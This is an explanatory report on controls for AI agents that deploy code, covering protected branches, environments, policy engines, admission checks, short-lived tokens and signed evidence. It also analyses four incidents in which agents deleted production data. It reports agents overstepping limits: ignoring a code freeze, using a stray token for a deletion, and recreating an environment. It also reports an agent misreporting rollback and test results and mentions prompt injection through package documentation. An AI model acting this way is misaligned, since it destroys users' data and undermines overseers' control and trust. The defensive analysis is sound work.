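# Safety controls for AI agents that deploy code or change infrastructure: deployment gates, signed artefacts and vulnerability scans

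## What lies between an agent's change and production?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to edit files and run commands. Agents now write software, propose it for merging and operate the cloud services it runs on. Some can put their own changes into production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. Software teams first built most of the controls on such changes for people. A change travels through a pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys it. The pipeline can include deployment gates, points where a change stops unless it meets stated conditions. NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the route into seven phases (plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy, operate) and allows for a gate at any of them.

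This section uses one example throughout. An engineer asks an agent to make a company's payments service faster, and the agent makes three edits. It rewrites a slow database query. It adds a dependency, a package of someone else's code that the build will pull in, to cache results. It also renames a database in the company's infrastructure as code, which is a set of text files that a tool uses to create servers, networks, databases and permissions. The rename is the most dangerous of the three edits, although it looks like tidying up, because infrastructure tools carry out some renames by deleting the old database and creating an empty one under the new name.

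### From request to live system

The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the code's history, so its edits don't affect anyone yet. When it finishes, it makes a commit, a saved snapshot of the files with an author's name attached. Git, the usual tool for this, identifies each commit by a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, which changes if the file changes. The agent then opens a change request (a "pull request" on GitHub) to merge the branch into the main code. Reviewers read the change there, in a view that shows how the branch differs from the main code. The pipeline usually runs the tests at this stage too, along with a vulnerability scan, an automated search of code, dependencies, images or running systems for security flaws.

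After the merge, the query and the dependency go into a build, which turns source code and packages into an artefact, the file that the pipeline deploys, such as a container image. The database rename does not go into the artefact. An infrastructure tool instead reads the text files, compares them with what already exists and computes a plan, which lists what it will create, change and delete. A team that checks only its artefacts will therefore miss the rename.

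An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact or change, for example that its tests passed. Provenance is an attestation that records the source an artefact was built from, the build system that built it and how it was built. Both terms appear in SLSA's *Build* terminology, part of an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user. The same terminology defines "source" as something that persons directly authored or reviewed. On a literal reading, a commit that an agent wrote and nobody reviewed is not source, although a build system will still compile it.

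These records matter because a check covers only what the checker looked at. According to SLSA, code can change after a scan at any link between the repository and the user. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, lists other ways sound evidence can mislead: a test result can be out of date, or correct but attached to the wrong commit, and a genuine approval can cover an earlier version. Koch proposes tying every piece of evidence to the digest of the exact thing it describes, and checking again immediately before the merge or deployment takes effect.

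Deployment installs the artefact on production machines and applies the infrastructure plan. Many teams deploy first to staging, a copy of production used for testing. A person may make the final decision, or a policy engine may, which is a program that applies written rules to the facts it is given and returns allow or deny. Once the change is live, monitoring tracks errors and response times, and a rollback can restore the previous version.

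For the payments change, the checks fall as follows.

| Point on the route | Check | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Limits on the agent's files, network and credentials | Edits or commands outside the task |
| Change request | Tests | A faster query that returns wrong totals |
| Change request | Vulnerability scan | A dependency with a known flaw |
| Merge | Approval by someone other than the author | Any of the three edits, if the reviewer notices |
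| Before the artefact deploys | Verification of signature and provenance | An artefact from some other commit or build system |
| Before the plan applies | Review of the plan by a policy engine or a person | Deletion of the live database |
| After deployment | Monitoring and rollback | A slow or failing query, once customers have met it |

The protection in the last row is weaker than it looks, because rolling back the artefact restores the old query but not the data in a deleted database.

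A company that handles payments often has to show outsiders that such checks exist and work. In a SOC 2 examination, an auditor gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)* page describes PCI DSS as a baseline of technical and operational requirements for protecting payment account data, meant for any organisation that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data or could affect its security.

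### Three levels of access

How many of these checks an agent meets depends on what it can reach.

**The agent proposes changes.** GitHub runs its Copilot cloud agent this way. The agent can push to only one branch. It cannot approve or merge a change request, or mark one as ready for review. The person who asked for the work cannot approve it either. By default, the repository's automated workflows do not start until someone with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button. In the payments example, the agent's part would end with the change request.

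**The agent triggers a pipeline that deploys.** Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson for teams that use its coding agent Claude Code, describes such a setup for an insurer's customer portal. (CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment.) A separate server for each environment gives the agent release, status and rollback tools. The staging job's token works only for staging, so the production server rejects it. In staging the agent releases a version, waits five minutes for error rates, and rolls back if any part of the service fails on more than 1% of requests. In production a script called a hook runs before each release and blocks it until a named release manager has authorised it through a change ticket. If the hook fails to run, the release does not happen. Rollback needs no fresh approval because the company approved that procedure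 in advance.

**The agent acts on production directly.** Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud systems. It can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool that its assigned permissions allow, including those that restart a service, resize a machine or grant someone a role. It can also work at the other two levels, by filing a work item for a person or starting a pipeline workflow, so the customer chooses the level.

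Pipeline gates constrain agents at the first two levels because changes there can reach production only through the pipeline. A direct command goes from the agent to the cloud provider's control interface, so there is no merge to approve and no artefact with a signature to verify. If the agent renames the payments database by command, the company's tests and scans have nothing to check, even if they are working perfectly. Agents with this kind of access have already done damage in production.

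Other controls are needed at that level. Microsoft separates the permissions that determine what an agent can access from the "run mode" that determines whether it must ask before acting. The agent proposes a command and waits for approval in review mode, but runs it and reports afterwards in autonomous mode. New agents start with read-only access. If one needs to restart something, it can ask an administrator to lend their credentials for that one action, after which it returns to its own identity. The product also blocks delete commands and changes to any resource with a read-only lock. These blocks are specific to this product, so a general coding agent running in a terminal with an administrator's key can do anything the key allows.

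So the agent's credentials determine its level of access, whatever the workflow diagram shows. A coding agent that has only opened change requests still has direct access to production if it runs on a laptop that stores a production password. Where the check runs also matters. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes checks inside the agent's own process as the most common kind and structurally the weakest, because the same team changes the agent and the check in the same deployment, and whatever breaks the agent can also break the check. Anthropic's hook fits that description fairly closely unless administrators manage it centrally. The staging token does not, because the refusal happens on the production server, out of the agent's reach.

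NIST is more cautious than the vendors. In its current demonstration, AI "does not independently deploy or modify production environments", and people review everything it generates. Agents that carry out whole workflows are planned for a later phase of the project.

### What changes when the author is an agent

The evidence that agents write worse code than people is mixed, and there are stronger reasons for treating agents differently. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 change requests from five commercial agents with a matched set from people. Overall, the agents' code was less likely to contain a security smell, a pattern such as a password written into the source (odds ratio 0.63). Teams reverted the work of OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human work. Quality varied considerably between vendors. The sample covers only public repositories and ends in July 2025, so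 it is a weak guide to private payments code and to current agents.

The best-documented strain on human review is the volume of changes. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) notes that Codex alone opened more than 400,000 change requests in two months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the average active developer was opening 44.3 change requests a month, up from 21.2. Total volume was 3.1 times as high, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice the load. The share of change requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the remaining human review was approval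 without a comment.

Reverts and later fixes stayed flat at that company, which is some reassurance. But a steady merge rate is poor evidence of quality once review has become lenient or automated, as He and colleagues point out, and these results come from a single, unusually keen company. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure on review across organisations, and quotes one firm, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. For the payments change, the "if the reviewer notices" in the table is therefore a big assumption.

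*Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a fintech startup, notes that agents ran shell scripts no faster than a person's script would run, but far more often, many times a day as a routine part of the work. An old weakness, such as a script that reads the wrong test status before merging, then has many more chances to do harm. Speed matters separately when an agent has direct access, because the database can be gone before anyone has read the agent's explanation of the rename.

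Agents also tend to use people's accounts. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* observes that when an agent acts with an engineer's credentials, every later log shows the engineer. This undermines separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve or release it. If one agent opens the payments request from an engineer's account and another approves it from a colleague's, the record shows two people, though possibly neither read the change. At the startup, the credentials that let an agent session approve a change also let it suspend the rule requiring that approval.

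*Who Approved This?* lists several remedies, including separate accounts for automation and a setting that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push code. None of them takes effect until a team sets it up. GitHub's cloud agent signs its commits under its own name and lists the requesting developer as co-author. Anthropic also gives each automated run its own identity, so that the log separates the agent's actions from those of the engineer who started it.

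Finally, an agent may act on text that it was only meant to read. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will process, such as a bug report or a package's documentation. GitHub filters out hidden characters and withholds from the agent any comments by people without write access to the repository. These measures do little about a visible instruction to run one more command during installation, placed in the documentation of the caching package that the payments agent has just chosen. Such documentation is full of real commands that the agent needs to run. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) raises this difficulty about existing defences, which their makers have not tested in software repositories.

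Better detection will reduce such attacks but not end them, so the same paper argues for deriving an agent's permissions from its task. An agent that is fixing a failing test or speeding up a query does not need write access to the pipeline and should not have it, because an agent that can rewrite the pipeline's configuration can also remove the gates.

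## What has gone wrong when agents could change production directly?

An agent that already has access to production can change it without removing any gates. In four publicised incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, an agent deleted something that a live service depended on, and according to the published accounts, nobody had asked for the deletion. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost data and the companies whose tools were involved, and both had reasons to put the blame elsewhere.

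### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

Replit sells a platform where people build and host apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post that quotes Fast Company. After more than a week's work, he declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent then ran a database command, `npm run db:push`, without asking. Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which cites Lemkin's screenshots.

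The command's name suggests that it is a common type that makes a database match the structure defined in the code. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that developers are supposed to use such commands only on development databases, because they delete any data that no longer fits. Madden leads engineering on Prisma, a widely used database toolkit. At SaaStr, development and production used the same database, so the agent had direct access to live records whenever it did ordinary development work. SaaStr says nobody there had realised this.

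The freeze consisted of instructions typed to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but none of them changed the agent's permissions.

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. That explanation deserves little weight, because the agent was wrong about the rollback and, according to LatestLY, had also invented 4,000 users and misreported test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, which could explain the bad advice without any intent to deceive. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

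Replit then began to give apps separate development and production databases, at first as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure still reach production when the user publishes the app, but the platform flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. One of its warnings, which applies to the payments example, is that the data in a renamed table or column will be lost unless the user confirms the rename.

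### Kiro: what Amazon disputes

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let AWS's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. A 13-hour interruption followed in Cost Explorer, where customers track their AWS spending. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, who said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report at length. According to the published accounts, AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and the engineer did not need the second approval that AWS would normally require. The accounts don't explain what task the engineers had set or how AWS restored the service.

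Amazon answered the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had inquired about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

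The two accounts disagree mainly about which failure to call the cause. Amazon's reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted it, but that person would first have had to choose deletion as the repair. Kiro's default prompt is also a weaker defence than it sounds, because only the engineer running the tool has to answer it. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, makes sense on either account, but The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

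Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about another outage, involving the company's Amazon Q Developer tool, but this claim remains unresolved. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the fault was in an internal system. Neither incident is related to the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which took down Snapchat and Venmo and which Amazon traced to a bug in its automation software.

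In March 2026 the dispute spread to Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report based on an internal briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a run of incidents. Amazon denied to Fortune that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). It repeated the denial in its own post, which *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to 11 March. The post said that none of the incidents discussed involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

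Roytburg cites other evidence against the denial. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and the reference to AI-assisted changes was missing from the later one. CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" in deployments to the most critical parts of the retail site. That phrase could describe many measures besides sign-off by a senior engineer, so the sign-off rule is best treated as unconfirmed. Amazon itself did announce the peer review at AWS.

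### PocketOS: a token for domain names that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a block of disk storage) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

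Two later accounts confuse some details. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) says the agent used an AWS key. Crane and Railway both say it was a Railway API token, a password that programs use to send commands to the hosting service. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domain names, and the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token was on the user's machine and adds that it had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) describes the coding tool, Cursor, as "operated by Anthropic", but Crane's statement says that Anthropic's product was the model running in Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6.

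Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token effectively had full power. Abdelwahab replies that some tokens were limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the creation steps made the broad kind the easiest to get. Those limits mostly govern where a token works, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume unless Railway also restricted its actions.

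The agent also had written rules against destructive actions. The one it quoted afterwards forbids destructive Git commands, so it did not strictly cover the deletion, which was a call to a hosting provider. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and the project's own failed. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the systems receiving the commands have to enforce the limits.

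Railway already had a control that would have helped. It waited 48 hours before deleting a volume when a person requested the deletion through its dashboard, but it carried out API deletions immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the API eleven days earlier. An employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

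PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane's statement dates from about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newer data still seemed lost. But Railway kept separate offsite copies in case of disaster, and it recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too.

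### Supabase: production in the slot for a disposable database

The main source for the July 2026 case is a Reddit post by a pseudonymous developer. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes the case in detail. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website, whose live database ran on the hosting service Supabase. They connected Claude Opus 5 directly to that database and allowed it to run commands and repair problems with the content and the schema (the definition of the tables).

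The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a schema. Older versions of Prisma work out what a schema should look like by replaying its whole history of changes in a spare "shadow" database. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt, because it isn't supposed to contain anything worth keeping. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped it and began to rebuild the tables from an outdated set of files.

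All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The tables for blog posts and API keys were themselves deleted, because the old files had never defined them. The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer what it had done, so it behaved better after its mistake than Replit's agent did. Backups covered only part of the loss. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), and no business depended on the site.

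The name `migrate diff` doesn't suggest deletion, so a filter that blocks commands containing "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. A person approving a long series of commands might have done the same.

Madden argues that cases like this are failures of tools more than of agents, because database tools have long been easy for people to misuse and agents run into the same problems faster. Some tools' safety warnings include the option that overrides them, so an agent trying to finish a task can see how to bypass the warning. Although Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that needs no shadow database, Prisma's documentation already warned users not to enter the same address for the main and shadow databases, which suggests that people could make this mistake too. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with production credentials from opening its own connection to the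 database.

### What would have stopped them

Tests, signatures and vulnerability scans at a deployment gate would not have stopped the deletions at Replit, PocketOS or the Supabase project, because the agents sent commands straight to live systems. A scan for stored passwords might have found PocketOS's token beforehand, but only if it covered the file containing the token. Kiro's case is harder to judge, because the published accounts don't make clear how its change reached production. Even in a pipeline, a valid signature would have shown where the change came from without showing that the deletion was safe.

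These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents cause failures. They became public because a victim posted about them or employees spoke to a newspaper, and nobody knows how many similar losses stayed private. The number of sessions without incident is also unknown, though it must be very large. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases. Without these counts, we also can't tell whether agents delete production data more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the reports include no figures to support this.

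Restricted credentials are the only control in the table below that would probably have prevented all four deletions. Reviewing a plan would have come too late in the Supabase case, because the wipe happened while Prisma was still working out the differences. A second approver helps only if the system blocks changes that person hasn't approved. Lemkin had in effect demanded approval for every change, but the agent could still access the database.

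| Case | Restricted credentials | Plan review | Second approver | Separate backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Would have prevented it: access to a development database only | Probably, if the review showed the data loss | Probably, if the platform enforced approval | Rollback restored the data |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Would have prevented it: a role unable to delete the environment | Probably, if the plan listed the deletion | Probably; AWS added peer review afterwards | Little bearing: the reported harm was downtime |
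| PocketOS, April 2026 | Would have prevented it: a token for domain names only | Only if Railway's API required it | Only if Railway's API required it | Customer's backups shared the volume; Railway's offsite copies saved the data |
| Supabase project, July 2026 | Would have prevented it: a test database or read-only access | No: the wipe came during the comparison | Only if the approver noticed the production address | Partial; the developer rebuilt some content |

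## How does a deployment gate stop an agent's change?

In a deployment gate, one program checks whether a change meets the conditions, and another blocks the change until it does. Lemkin's code freeze at SaaStr had a condition but nothing to enforce it. A gate works on an agent only if the block comes from a system that the agent must go through and cannot reconfigure. The payments change, with its faster query, new caching package and renamed database, can encounter four such systems on its way to production. They differ in what they can inspect and who can switch them off.

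### The protected branch

A code host such as GitHub can protect a branch by refusing any update that breaks the branch's rules. Teams usually protect the main branch, because the pipeline builds from it. An administrator can require approving reviews and status checks (results that the pipeline or an outside service attaches to a commit).

The host relies on a check's reported status and does not verify the work behind it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check counts as satisfied if its status is successful, neutral or skipped. If a misconfigured pipeline skips the vulnerability scan for the payments change, the merge can go ahead as if the scan had found nothing. Anyone with write access to the repository can also set the status of any check, so an agent with that access could mark its own scan as passed. An administrator can prevent this by naming the one app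 whose result counts.

Approvals have a similar weakness, since an agent may push new commits after a reviewer has approved the old ones. GitHub can cancel an approval whenever the set of changes differs from what the reviewer saw. Alternatively, it can keep the old approvals but require approval of the latest version from someone other than whoever pushed it. GitHub recommends cancelling approvals if a team is worried about someone slipping new content into an approved request. Cancelling takes more of the reviewers' time, especially when an agent answers every comment with another commit.

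Test results can also go out of date. Two agents' changes may each pass their tests but break the service once both are merged. GitHub's strict setting reduces this risk by requiring a branch to include the latest code from the main branch before it merges. On busy repositories, a merge queue automatically tests each change against the latest version of the main branch.

By default, branch rules do not apply to people with administrator permissions, so the gate does not stop an agent that works through an administrator's account. A team can choose a separate setting that applies the rules to administrators too, but administrators can still switch the rules off.

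### The deployment environment

After the merge, a job in the pipeline deploys the artefact. GitHub lets a team define production as an "environment" with its own rules, and any job that names the environment waits until it has satisfied them. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, one of whom must approve, and can stop whoever started a deployment from approving it. It can also restrict which branches may deploy, impose a delay of up to 30 days, or leave the decision to an outside system such as a monitoring service.

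The built-in rules depend on where a job comes from and who started it, not on what the artefact contains. Their strength is their control over credentials. If the environment requires approval, GitHub withholds the secrets stored there, such as a deployment password, until a reviewer approves the job, so a job that ran without approval would have no credentials to log in with.

Some settings behave in ways a team might not expect. One option restricts deployment to protected branches, but if the repository has none, every branch can deploy. Jobs that run on a company's own machines do not get an isolated container, so other programs on the same machine may be able to read the secrets. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, so most payments code cannot use them. Administrators can bypass the environment's rules by default, although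 a team can disable this.

### The policy engine

Teams mostly choose branch and environment rules from a fixed set. A policy engine lets them write their own, such as a rule that no deployment may include a package with a serious known flaw. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source engine, and its *Introduction* describes how it separates making a decision from enforcing it. The pipeline sends the engine structured data about a change, receives a decision, and must then enforce that decision.

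The engine can evaluate only the data it receives. If the pipeline sends the scan result and the number of approvals but not the infrastructure plan, no rule can catch the renamed database. A source may also supply evidence for something it cannot establish. Koch proposes that engineers list in advance what each source can establish. For instance, a test runner can show that tests passed, but not that a person authorised the release. The gate would reject any evidence outside its source's list.

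The people who maintain the rules can weaken this gate. So can anyone who can edit the pipeline, by deleting the step that calls the engine or by making the pipeline ignore the result.

### The admission check

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, a system that spreads them across a group of machines called a cluster. Every change to the cluster arrives as a request to its API server. The server first checks who sent the request and whether they have permission. It then runs admission controllers, pieces of code that can alter or reject the request before the change takes effect. If any controller rejects the request, the change is blocked, according to the Kubernetes project.

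This gate covers more than a protected branch does, because it checks changes an agent makes by typing a command directly as well as changes made through the pipeline. For example, it can reject any image that lacks a valid signature. But it doesn't check requests that only read data, so an agent with the right permissions can still copy passwords stored in the cluster. It also doesn't cover anything outside the cluster. If the payments database is a separate cloud service, the command that renames it doesn't go through the Kubernetes server.

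A team's own check often runs on a separate server, called a webhook, which can go down. By default, Kubernetes then rejects the requests that the webhook should have checked (failing closed), but a team can choose to let them through (failing open). Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* suggests failing open for webhooks that modify requests, provided that another controller checks the final result. Kubernetes also has a built-in controller that uses an outside service to check images. It is off by default, and the sample configuration in the documentation allows images through when the service fails, so a team that copied the sample unchanged would lose the gate whenever the service failed.

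Only a cluster administrator can configure the built-in controllers, but webhook settings are objects in the cluster, so anyone with permission to edit them can weaken the gate. The Kubernetes project advises limiting that permission to trusted users and programs. An agent with broad rights to repair a cluster may well have this permission, even if nobody realised that those rights included the power to remove a gate.

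### Keeping credentials and rules out of the agent's reach

None of the four gates can stop an agent that can bypass them. The agent at PocketOS met an obstacle, found a token and used it, apparently without trying to escape anything. Anthropic has tested for similar behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model Anthropic released in November and another recent model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in a few per cent of scenarios, compared with well over a third for an earlier model. The rate in ordinary work may be quite different because the sandbox was weakened for the test, but a company whose agents run many times a day cannot rely on a low rate to protect its database.

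It is safer to leave no production credential where the agent can find it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how the company does this in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents inside the pipeline. In an ordinary pipeline job on GitHub, every program can read the tokens held in configuration files and environment variables. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so it puts the agent in a separate container behind a firewall. The agent still has to contact a language model and various tools, which require tokens. It sends those requests through programs in other containers, which hold the tokens and add them to the requests.

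The agent cannot write to the repository directly. It saves its proposed changes and exits. A series of fixed checks then removes secrets, filters the content and enforces limits, such as a maximum of three change requests per run. GitHub applies the approved changes in a separate job with its own restricted permissions. The checks make it harder for a hijacked agent to leak data or flood a project with requests. They don't test whether a change is a good idea, so a well-formed request to rename the payments database would pass.

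Anthropic applies the same principle to deployment, where an agent may act up to the production gate but cannot pass it. In its lesson's example, an insurer's agent reaches its deployment tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. In Claude Code, a rule that permits an MCP tool names the server and the tool but not the details of each call. If staging and production shared one tool on one server, permission to use it in staging would also cover production. The insurer therefore has a separate server for each environment.

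**Short-lived tokens.** Something still needs permission to deploy, and that should be the pipeline job. Traditionally, a team created a password at its cloud provider and stored a copy on GitHub, where it remained valid until someone replaced it. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes an alternative that needs no stored password:

1. An administrator at the cloud provider specifies which GitHub workflows may take on which role.
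2. When a job runs, GitHub issues it with a signed identity token that lists the repository, branch, commit, workflow and environment, among other facts.
3. The job presents this token to the cloud provider, which compares the facts with the administrator's conditions.
4. If they match, the provider returns an access token that works only for the duration of the job.

In GitHub's example, the identity token expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. If an agent found either token in an old file, as the PocketOS agent did with Railway's, the token would almost certainly have expired. A short life doesn't limit what the job can do while the token is valid, so the role still needs narrow permissions. The conditions also matter, because a cloud provider that checks only the repository's name could give production access to a workflow that an agent wrote on its own branch. If the provider also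 requires the production environment, the job must first satisfy that environment's rules.

A gate cannot apply different rules to an agent and an engineer if they share an account. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has its own identity, and GitHub links each of its commits to the log of the session that produced it. The US has no settled guidance on agent identities. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from a cybersecurity centre within NIST, sets out considerations for a possible project. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), gives deploying code to production as an example of what agents might do. The centre is still inviting comments.

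**Protected pipeline files.** The instructions that tell a pipeline to run the tests and the scan usually sit in the same repository as the code, so an agent that can edit the code can often edit them too. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds its workflow files, because workflows can have access to secrets. Relying on reviewers to notice these changes is a weak defence when they have twice as many changes to read. A team can instead name an owner for that folder and require the owner's approval for any change to it. This requirement should also cover any scripts that the workflow calls. The policy engine's rules are safer in a separate repository that the agent cannot write to.

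People can also be tempted to loosen the criteria when a change fails. Koch would freeze the criteria once checking begins, so that neither people nor the agent could loosen them to pass a failed change. Any new rule would apply only to later changes.

### Signed evidence for each deployment

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) combines many of these ideas in one design. The agent can plan and work freely but has no authority to carry out certain high-risk actions, such as deploying to production. To request such an action, it must collect signed evidence from independent services and submit it to a central program, the hub, which decides whether the action goes ahead. Salfeld-Nebgen compares the agent to a courier, which carries the evidence but cannot forge it because it doesn't have the services' signing keys.

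Suppose the payments change is ready at noon. The agent tells the hub that it wants to deploy to production. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it requires. The agent then contacts three services: the test pipeline, the code review system and the security scanner. Each checks its own condition and signs a statement containing the result, the identifier and an expiry time, here 12:05. The last column of the table gives the rules in Salfeld-Nebgen's sample policy.

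| Service | Signed facts about the payments change | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Test pipeline | Tests passed and ran 91% of the code | Tests passed and ran at least 80% of the code |
| Code review | Two approvals, no unresolved comments | At least two approvals, no unresolved comments |
| Security scanner | No critical or high-severity flaws | No critical or high-severity flaws |

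At 12:03 the agent returns with all three attestations. The hub verifies each signature against a public key it already holds for that service. It also confirms that every attestation has the right identifier and that none has expired or is missing. It then applies the policy, which is written in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. The hub denies deployments by default, so it allows this one only because the facts meet every condition in the rule. It then either deploys the change itself or gives the agent a signed token that permits this action and little else.

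Suppose the agent is delayed and returns at 12:09, with fresh attestations from the test pipeline and the review system but the old one from the scanner. The hub rejects the request without applying the policy, and the agent has to go back to the scanner. If someone published a high-severity flaw in the caching package at 12:06, and the scanner has picked it up, the new attestation will list it and the policy will block the deployment. The agent cannot substitute a clean scan from yesterday's release, because that attestation has a different identifier.

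The hub logs each decision with its evidence. Each entry includes a cryptographic summary of earlier entries, so altering an old entry invalidates the later ones. Because the policy always produces the same result from the same facts, an outsider can verify the signatures, rerun the policy and confirm that the hub's decision was correct.

The sample version has some gaps, as the payments example shows. The expiry time applies to the attestation, not the scan. If the scanner signs a saved result from last week, the attestation will still appear current, so the signed facts should include the time of the scan. The sample test result also contains no digest of the artefact, and a team would need to add one to show that the tests ran on the file about to go live. None of the three services examines the infrastructure plan. If the pipeline applied the plan in the same deployment, the payments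 change could satisfy every condition and still delete the database.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several broader limits. The hub governs only the actions someone classed as high-risk, and it enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. A statement with a valid signature may still be false if an attacker has taken over the signing service or stolen its key. Facts can change between the check and the deployment, even within the expiry window. The design also provides no way to tell whether the agent's request matches what its user wanted, or whether a series of acceptable requests adds up to something harmful. Collecting the evidence takes time and engineering work, which may not be worthwhile for routine actions.

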